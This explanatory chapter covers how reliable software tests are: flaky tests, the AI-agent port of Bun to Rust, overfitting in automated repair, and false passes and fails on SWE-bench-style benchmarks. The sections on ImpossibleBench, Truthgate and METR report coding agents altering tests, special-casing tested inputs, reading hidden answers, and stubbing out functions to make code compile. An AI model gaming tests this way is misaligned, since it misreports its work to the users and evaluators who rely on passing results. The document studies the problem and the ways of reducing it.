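In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-Tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with more than 28,000 methods and found pseudo-tested ones in every project, including well-tested projects. They examined 101 of these closely and concluded that, for most, developers would not consider the missing check worth writing. A method that only writes a debugging message, for example, can be pseudo-tested without much harm. Somebody therefore needs to review the pseudo-tested methods to see which ones matter, and for a backup script the first should be the function that copies the data.

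### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

A *flaky test*, like a flaky build, gives different results on the same code. The result may depend on which of two threads finishes first, on a network connection, or on data that another test left behind.

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. In 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail, the test was flaky. A Google engineer who saw a new failure therefore had good reason to suspect the test before the code.

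Even rare false failures add up in a large suite. If each of 500 tests independently fails on correct code once in a thousand runs, a correct change passes all of them only 61% of the time, so *s* in the formula falls from 1 to 0.61.

Teams respond by repeating the tests, which raises *s* again but also raises *f*, as rerunning builds does. Google let its engineers mark a test as flaky, after which the system reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. If a real fault makes such a test fail in one run out of five, the system reports it less than 1% of the time (0.2³).

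That calculation assumes that the runs are independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects, which contained 810 flaky tests. Three quarters of these belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests per cluster. The main causes were unreliable networks and outside services. One repair can fix a whole cluster, but rerunning a test immediately helps little while the network is down. Thirteen simultaneous failures may also look like thirteen faults in the code when they share one cause outside it.

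*Where Do Our Flaky Tests Come From?* (Listfield, 2017), an article from Google, reports that larger tests tend to be flakier. This makes it harder to replace stand-ins with real databases and services. A test that includes more of the real system can expose more faults, but it also fails more often for reasons unrelated to the change.

### When a pass is strong evidence

A suite can have a very low *f*. It helps if the tests cover a wide range of behaviour and have caught deliberately planted faults. It also helps if different people wrote the tests and the code, because those people are less likely to share a misunderstanding.

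Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a browser, illustrates what an independent test suite adds. It is meant to be a drop-in replacement for an older program, Node.js, which has its own tests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun passed 403 of 415 Node.js tests for web requests, 191 of 224 for encrypted connections, and 22 of 110 for the inspector, which debugging tools connect to. Bun's developers had got their own suite to pass completely three months earlier. Many of the failures probably reflect features that Bun's developers have not built, rather than mistakes. But somebody who needs a replacement for Node.js needs those features too, and Bun's own suite could not show that they were missing.

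### An existing suite guides a port

The same project is also one of the best arguments for tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's founder, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, which Sumner estimates would have taken three engineers about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model that did the translation, so he is not a neutral source.

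Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against the new version without being translated. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made 1.39 million comparisons. About 64 agents at a time worked through the files, then some 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests. Early on, the agents made code compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Two days after the first full run on the CI service, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

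These passes were stronger evidence of correctness than usual because the tests existed before the agents wrote any code, and the old program had already established the right results, which removes much of the oracle problem. Two other agents also reviewed each piece of code and were told to assume that it was wrong. One of them found a case where the program would have released the same memory twice, in code that compiled without errors. Willison (2026) reports that Ladybird, a browser project, similarly began an AI-assisted port to Rust with parts of its JavaScript engine that already had extensive tests.

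### What people found after the tests had passed

By 8 July, before the official release, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The team had fixed all of them. The four that he explains in detail show how faults got past more than a million comparisons:

- One call stood inside a `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from release builds together with everything in it. The equivalent in Zig runs in every build. Debug builds worked, so tests on a debug build could not have found the fault.
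- Reading a certain kind of text crashed the program if the text had an odd number of bytes.
- A placeholder value reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit.
- An update command displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Either no test ran that command, or none compared what it displayed with the right text.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Over the years, Bun's developers had written tests for the mistakes people make when writing Zig, but translation produced other mistakes. The value of *f* depends on both the test suite and the kind of work being tested.

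The old Zig version is also evidence of the suite's limits. It still contained at least 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes, even though the team had been running the tests on every commit. One bug leaked about 3 MB of memory on each call to the function that bundles a project. After 2,000 calls, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. A test that bundles a project once and compares the output passes in both versions.

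After the merge, the team added fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs automatically, for all of Bun's parsers. By July, fuzzing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing can try inputs that a test suite doesn't, but it usually checks only whether the program crashed, so it would usually miss a mistake like "oxfmtr", which doesn't cause a crash.

Version 1.4.0, the first official release in Rust, appeared on 20 August. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 14 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a common way of comparing objects in tests raised an error. Bun doesn't attribute these regressions to the port in the notes, and it would be hard to attribute all 14 to it, because 1.4.0 also contained many new features and about 2,900 other fixes. The regressions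 show that faults reached users after the tests had passed, but they can't be added to the 19.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics also accused somebody of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass. That could be true even if, as Sumner says, nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and it isn't necessarily a fault. One existing test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error because the old version ran out of space. The Rust version needs less space, so it read the file correctly and failed the test. It is sensible to change a test that fails correct behavior, but an outsider has to read each altered test to tell such a correction from a lowered standard.

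Some users ran their own checks. Prisma, whose hosting service runs customers' programs on Bun, had seen the old version leak memory and database connections fail to recover after a virtual machine was paused and resumed. It tested the Rust version for both problems, then launched its public beta on that version before the official release. For Prisma's purposes, those few checks may have been better evidence than the 60,000 tests, because Prisma already knew that the old version failed the checks.

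## What happens when code is written or selected to pass the tests?

Suppose the administrator of the nightly backup checks only that the new file is at least as large as yesterday's. This check works fairly well while the script's author is trying to copy the database, because a large file usually comes from copying a lot of data. If the author is only trying to produce a large file, padding it with zeros is easier, and the size no longer indicates whether the data is there.

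This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Repairing Automated Repair* (2023), a set of lecture slides on tools that fix bugs, opens with the related "cobra effect", named after a probably apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

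The previous section called the chance that a wrong change passes *f*. Its value depends on where the wrong changes come from, so a value estimated from ordinary mistakes can be far too low once passing is the aim. There are three ways in which aiming at the tests produces more false passes:

- Selection: somebody generates many attempts and keeps one that passes, including any wrong attempt that passes by luck.
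- Training: developers reward a model for passing, which makes whatever the passing attempts had in common more frequent.
- Exploitation: a programmer or an agent works out what the test examines and satisfies that instead of doing the task.

### Repair tools that deleted the failing code

Researchers encountered this problem in automated program repair well before language models could write useful patches. A typical repair tool takes a program that fails at least one test in its test suite, tries many small changes to the code, and accepts a version that passes every test. GenProg, the best-known tool of this kind, deletes pieces of code or copies them from elsewhere in the program, then builds new versions from the ones that pass the most tests. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in C programs. The developers of two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, reported repairs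 for 24 of 24 and 54 of 105 defects, respectively.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it removed the defect.

| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
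|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletes code only) | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs were not even plausible. Some of the test scripts checked only that the patched program returned an exit code of zero, so they accepted patches whose output was wrong. Most of the plausible patches were wrong too, because the test suites did not cover what the patches had broken.

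Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a line or returning early from a function. If a piece of code causes a test to fail and no other test depends on it, removing that code makes the whole suite pass. Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and others introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality, and it did at least as well as the three more elaborate tools.

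The 105 defects were a harsh test because 36 of them were deliberate changes to what the program did, not bugs. Even so, there were at most three correct patches for the other 69.

Better tests can rule out a repair tool's wrong patches, but they don't necessarily help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects. It produced no patches. That is an improvement, since a visible failure is better than a false pass. One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the right patches. A later tool could construct correct patches for 20 of the defects, and GenProg could have constructed only three of those. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, for 224 bugs in another collection, automatically generated tests changed the patches but rarely turned a wrong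 patch into a correct one.

Qi and colleagues also note that human developers' patches for the same programs were typically correct. The developers knew what the programs were for, so a test suite could be good enough to check their work yet much too weak to guide a search that relied on tests alone.

### Measuring overfitting with a second test suite

Code *overfits* a test suite if it passes those tests but fails others that check the same requirements. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured this using 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six exercises in an introductory course, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor had written one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other mostly by machine to cover every branch of a model solution. They gave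 a repair tool one suite and then tested its patches on the other.

GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) often broke behavior that the first suite did not test. When RSRepair patched a program that already passed most of its tests, it often made the program worse. Patches overfitted less when the first suite had higher coverage, although coverage alone is a weak measure of a suite. They also overfitted less when the instructor's suite guided the repair instead of the generated one.

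The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. The students never saw the instructor's tests. A grading system showed them only how many tests their program had passed, but they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline, which was evidently enough for them to overfit.

The exercises were small (the instructor's solutions had 13 to 24 lines), so the amount of overfitting may be different in large systems. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in repair tools that, instead of searching randomly, analyse what a program means and derive a patch from that.

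### Retrying until something passes

Repair research has since moved to agents based on language models. SWE-bench, the field's main benchmark, does not give the agent the tests that expose the bug, as *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) points out. An agent therefore can't use those tests to search for a patch, the way GenProg did. Outside a benchmark, anyone with a test suite can run an agent repeatedly and keep the first patch that passes.

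On a hard task, an attempt might be correct 5% of the time. As in the previous section, the suite passes 95% of correct attempts (*s*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*). By that section's formula, a passing attempt is correct 14% of the time. An attempt passes with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.3325, so at least one of ten independent attempts passes with probability 1 − 0.6675¹⁰, or 98%. The table shows how 10,000 such tasks would end if somebody stopped at the first pass.

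| Attempts allowed | Correct and passing | Wrong and passing | No pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 2,850 | 6,675 |
| 3 | 1,004 | 6,022 | 2,974 |
| 10 | 1,403 | 8,421 | 176 |
| 100 | 1,429 | 8,571 | 0 |

In every row, one pass in seven is correct, because retrying changes neither *s* nor *f*. But retrying turns visible failures into false passes, as the first section explained, so after ten attempts more than four fifths of these tasks end with a wrong patch that passes the tests.

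Retrying produces more correct patches, but each extra one comes with six extra wrong ones. Retrying is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong patch is less than a sixth of the benefit from a correct one. That might be true for a throwaway script, but it is unlikely to be true for a payroll system.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) discusses why retrying looks more promising than this. Researchers often measure the share of tasks for which at least one of many attempts is correct, and that share keeps growing with the number of attempts. In the example, it is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. A perfect verifier would identify a correct attempt whenever there was one, so retrying would achieve that 99%. Unit tests are imperfect verifiers, so retrying cannot guarantee a correct result. With the suite in the example,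 correct results never rise above 14%, regardless of the number of attempts.

When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying also makes the average pass less likely to be correct. Suppose half the tasks are like the one above and half are easy ones that an agent gets right 80% of the time. If agents stop after one attempt, 70% of passes are correct. If they are allowed up to ten, the figure drops to 54%, because nearly all the additional passes are on hard tasks. Only 26% of passes on the third attempt are correct, so it is worth recording how many attempts a patch took.

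### Training on tests that reject correct work

Unlike selecting code that passes the tests, training a model on test results (a form of reinforcement learning) changes the model, so a flaw in the tests can affect everything it writes afterwards.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub projects. Each task combines a problem report with the tests that accompanied the project's own fix. The usual check confirms only that the project's fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, so it can't detect tests that require something missing from the report.

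Two auditors, the language models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for such demands. When either suspected one, agents wrote another fix that followed the report but differed in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), a test rejected a fix that the task's auditor considered reasonable.

One report specified a warning message but not its text, and the test required the project's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, the model added a warning every time. The two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training on that group rewards guessing or remembering a sentence more than fixing the problem.

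The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns only when some earn a reward and others don't. It learns almost nothing from a task whose test rejects every attempt. Of the tasks that the model never solved, which look very hard, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop the unsolved tasks, but the flawed tasks that influence training are among those that remain. These supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which the model learned.

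Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set, and tested it on two benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks gave 2.4 and 2.7 points more, whereas training on the original tasks did not improve the score on SWE-bench Pro. On a third set of tasks, which the researchers used to monitor progress, the model trained on original tasks reached 52.5% after 30 of the 80 training steps and then fell to 48.0%. The model trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. Goodhart's law would predict such a decline, but three runs of one small model are weak evidence for it, and the individual runs of the two groups overlapped on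 each benchmark.

The audit also found false passes. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26% were wrong under a strict rule, which required both auditors to call the patch wrong and a script to show that it broke something that used to work. The researchers wrote new tests that caught about a quarter of these false passes and trained the model again, but its scores showed no detectable change. This is only weak evidence that false passes do little harm in training, because the new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks, and the benchmarks also accept some wrong patches and so could miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues mention another 2026 project, Arctic-SWE, that reported a gain from stronger tests, though from single runs.

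In one result, training on a test did not noticeably increase the rate of false passes, contrary to expectation. On the tasks with new tests, those tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the old ones, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Eighty training steps may be too few for an increase to appear.

The number of passing patches judged wrong also depends on the judge. Opus 5.5 called 705 of the 1,854 wrong (38%), and GPT-6.1 Sol called 1,088 wrong (59%). Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more, at 0.80, on which tasks had an unfair test. The strict figure of 26% is probably too low, because it leaves out incomplete fixes and anything else the scripts could not demonstrate. But it may also include some patches that are fine. When two of the researchers independently checked 15 of the confirmed false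 passes, one judged only 10 to be wrong and the other only 12.

### Passing a test that no correct program can pass

An agent can also produce a false pass by exploiting the test. Such passes are hard to count on ordinary tasks, because honest solutions pass too. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by altering tests to contradict the task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the written task and, in the main experiments, to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent can pass only by violating the task, so its pass rate shows how often it exploits the tests.

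Researchers altered coding tasks so that no solution could both follow the instructions and pass the tests. They took the tasks from SWE-bench, where agents work in large existing projects, and LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. With a single changed result, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

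The most common methods were altering the tests, which the instructions forbade, and *special-casing* the tested input, which means writing code that treats that input differently from all others. Claude models mostly altered the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. More capable models generally had higher rates, but the newer Claude models had lower rates than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

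These percentages measure how often agents exploit tests when a task has no honest solution. Most everyday tasks have one, so the percentages don't show how often agents exploit tests in ordinary work. Tasks without an honest solution are not so rare, though, given how many tasks in SWE-Gym had tests that rejected correct fixes.

Later models vary widely in how often they pass impossible tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, passed 1.7%. Every pass came from special-casing, and no model passed a task with contradictory tests. The study is a preprint from a small laboratory, and its set-up differed from the original study's, so its figures can't be ranked against GPT-5's.

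Results on other tasks are similarly mixed. *CheatBench* (2026) covers ten kinds of task, including mathematics, office work and coding, and reports that cheating is common among current agents. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five benchmarks generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents' access to the internet and to each project's history varied, which may explain part of the pattern.

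### One model with three time horizons

Exploitation can make a measurement almost meaningless even when the evaluators detect it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained information that METR had hidden about the tests or answers.

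| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method assumes something about what would have happened without the cheating. Scoring the attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have completed honestly, and scoring them as successes gives it credit for tasks it might have failed without cheating. Leaving them out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

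METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### How much clearer instructions and hidden tests help

One reply is that exploitation comes from careless set-ups, and that developers can prevent it with clearer instructions, restricted access to tests and better rewards. There is good evidence for the first two remedies. The table shows how often agents passed impossible tasks before and after their instructions changed. The first five rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the last from Ghosh.

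| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 (OpenAI), SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
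| One sentence forbidding special-casing | Claude Sonnet 5.5, LiveCodeBench | 37% | 2% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to pass all the tests, so an agent that did so was arguably obeying. But GPT-5 and o3 also passed more than 85% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks when the instructions asked them only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. Telling them what to do about a faulty test helped much more.

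Strict instructions made far less difference on SWE-bench, which is closer to real work. The option to stop had a large effect there on OpenAI's models but a much smaller one on Claude Opus 4.1, so a remedy that works for one model may not work for another. Ghosh also tried adding sentences that announced a review or a recording of the session, which cut Sonnet 5.5's passes from 22 of 60 to between 6 and 8. None of the added sentences measurably reduced Sonnet 5.5's success on the original, solvable tasks.

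Hiding the tests reduced exploitation on SWE-bench to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only brought performance on those tasks back up and stopped agents from altering the tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased them. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback, increased both success and exploitation. Averaged over all the models, the share of ordinary tasks solved rose from 80% to 83% and the exploitation rate from 33% to 38%.

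The evidence for better rewards is weaker. The audit of SWE-Gym improved benchmark scores by a few points, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure exploitation. Their attempt to remove false passes from the reward had no detectable effect.

None of these measures removes the effect of selection, because a wrong patch can pass without any exploitation, as happened with GenProg, which had no instructions to disobey. Hidden tests don't always prevent this either. The students in Smith's study overfitted to tests they had never seen, and if somebody keeps rerunning an agent until it passes the hidden tests, each result reveals a little about them.

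## How often do coding benchmarks pass wrong solutions and fail right ones?

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, which makes them hard to exploit, but they can still pass a wrong patch or fail a correct one even when the agent doesn't try to cheat. Since 2025, several groups have rechecked results from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks and found many false passes and many false fails. The reported rates range from under 8% to nearly 60%, partly because the groups measured different things.

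### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task comes from a pull request, a patch submitted to an open-source project, that the project's developers accepted. The pull request fixed a reported problem (an *issue*) and added or changed some tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark uses this material. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the developers' fix, which serves as the *reference solution*. When the agent submits a patch, the benchmark adds the developers' tests and applies the rule from the first section: the tests that failed on the old code must now pass, and those that passed must still pass.

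To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark that requires larger changes and has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It gives the agent the problem, a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces.

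### Why the same tests can be too weak and too strict

Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one patch, and they know what that patch looks like. They have little reason to test for mistakes it doesn't make, so a different patch that makes one of them can pass. They also have little reason to keep its function names and error messages out of the tests, so a correct patch that uses different ones can fail.

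Suppose a user reports that the nightly backup overwrites yesterday's good copy with an incomplete one whenever the connection drops. The developers change the script so that it keeps the old copy and stops with the message "dump incomplete". Their test cuts the connection and checks only for that message. It would fail a patch that solves the problem by keeping the old copy but prints "backup failed", and pass one that overwrites the old copy and then prints "dump incomplete".

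*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with three sets of behaviour: *T* is what the tests check, *P* is what the task statement requires, and *G* is what the reference solution does. In a well-made task, *T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*, meaning that the tests check only what the statement requires and the reference solution does all of it. A false pass is possible if the tests omit something the statement requires, such as keeping yesterday's copy, and a false fail is possible if they check something it doesn't require, such as the wording of the message.

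### Passing patches that are wrong

The simplest way to look for false passes is to run more of the existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference solution passed. One of these patches was meant to make the web framework Django store session data in an older format, but it failed a test of Django's existing function for decoding that format. SWE-bench hadn't run this test because the pull request didn't change the file containing it. The 7.8% figure is firm evidence because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, and the researchers excluded unreliable tests and those that check only coding style.

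Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, which asks a language model for tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found a difference in behaviour between the agent's patch and the reference solution for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand:

- 22 were wrong. In the mathematics library SymPy, for example, creating a valid point under a certain setting raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned the check off under that setting, so SymPy also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates.
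- 4 were correct.
- 51 were impossible to judge, because the issue didn't say which behaviour the developers wanted.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which raises the agents' scores by about 6 points. They counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests before looking at any agent's patch. A language model first added tests for code that the reference solution affects but the old tests never run. It also rewrote tests that required incidental details of the reference solution. Then it created plausible wrong patches that still passed, and wrote tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.78%) from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score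 fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

Some of these rejections are debatable. In one task, agents had to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The reference solution converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they would fail if the password were configured as a number. The original test tried only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a developer could reasonably call these patches fragile rather than wrong.

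### How TestJack refutes a patch

Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by taking the requirements from the task statement and using the reference solution only to check the new tests. Their system, TestJack, audits each passing patch separately:

1. An agent based on GPT-5.5 sets up three copies of the project: one with the patch under audit, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The last copy reveals any official test that passes without a fix and so provides no evidence.
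2. The agent divides the task statement into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests check.
3. It searches the patch for code that the official tests never run, for signs of exploitation and for ordinary mistakes.
4. For each suspected mistake, it writes a test of the behaviour that the statement requires. The test must pass with the reference solution and fail with the patch.
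5. A second agent compares the test with the task statement, without using the reference solution to infer requirements. It rejects any test that demands something the statement doesn't ask for.
6. If at least one test survives, TestJack counts the patch as refuted.

Step 4 guards against tests whose expected result is wrong, because the reference solution would probably fail them. Step 5 guards against tests that only a copy of the reference solution would pass.

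One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The SWE-bench Pro task was to record the image files that belong to each album, so that other programs could show alternative covers. Its first requirement was a new database column for the file paths, followed by a full rescan of the music library. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to collect the filenames and added a field for them to the program's album object, but it never created the database column.

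The benchmark ran a single test for this task. Its only changed comparison checks that the scanner finds `cover.jpg` in a sample directory, which doesn't involve the database, so the patch passed. TestJack's test creates a temporary database, runs Navidrome's set-up steps on it and looks for the column. The reference solution passes this test, but the patch fails it. Navidrome's older database tests also fail with a missing-column error when the patch is applied, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

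Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks and showed that 1,545 of them (34.4%) were wrong. DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon use tests written for the benchmark, not taken from pull requests. The last column of the table is a new estimate, calculated from the audit's counts, of *f*, the chance that a wrong attempt passes. It assumes that every attempt that failed the official tests was wrong.

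| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Refuted, as a share of passes | Estimated *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passes that TestJack refuted varies sevenfold, but *f* hardly varies. On these estimates, all five sets of tests passed about a quarter of wrong attempts. A pass on SWE-bench Verified is more reliable mainly because the agents solved more of its tasks, so there were fewer wrong attempts.

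The estimates of *f* suggest that the tests in DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, which were designed to avoid the weaknesses of pull-request tests, are about as weak as the other benchmarks' tests. They are not weaker, even though Yao and colleagues point out that these two benchmarks have the highest refutation rates. They could even be stronger than the tests in SWE-bench Verified, where *f* would be higher if many of the 195 failing attempts were correct. If half of them were, *f* would be 38%.

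### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI looked for correct solutions that SWE-bench Verified fails, using the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The full share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but it can't be near 59%. Even 16.4% is more than the 5–10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed".

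In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too *narrow*, meaning they required a particular implementation. One of these tasks concerns Pylint, a Python code checker that can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make the diagrams show the types declared in the code. The reference solution does this with a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. The test file imports this function by name, so a patch that produces the right diagrams without defining `get_annotation` fails because the test file can't load.

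In another 18.8%, the tests were too *wide*, meaning they checked features the description left out. One example involves SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. The task described a bug where the function missed the answer 0 when the remainder was zero. The pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug described in the task but failed the tests for the other two issues.

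At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken (34.1%). "Broken" also covers tests that pass incomplete work, so the estimate isn't the share of tasks that fail correct solutions. It may also miss flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

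*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro for tests that are too strict. It gave two language models each task's statement and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The answer from both was no for 23% of tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. One flagged task is to stop Django from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year in a date field. The test requires the exact result "0-0-0", so it fails a patch that returns the date as entered, which Django already does with other invalid dates.

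To check the SWE-bench Verified tests they had flagged as too strict, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed. Counting those patches as correct would raise the scores of the top 30 submissions by 7 to 12 points.

Some of the 61% may be wrong patches that passed only because the tests had become too loose. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the flagged tests reject correct work, but the gain of up to 12 points is probably an overestimate.

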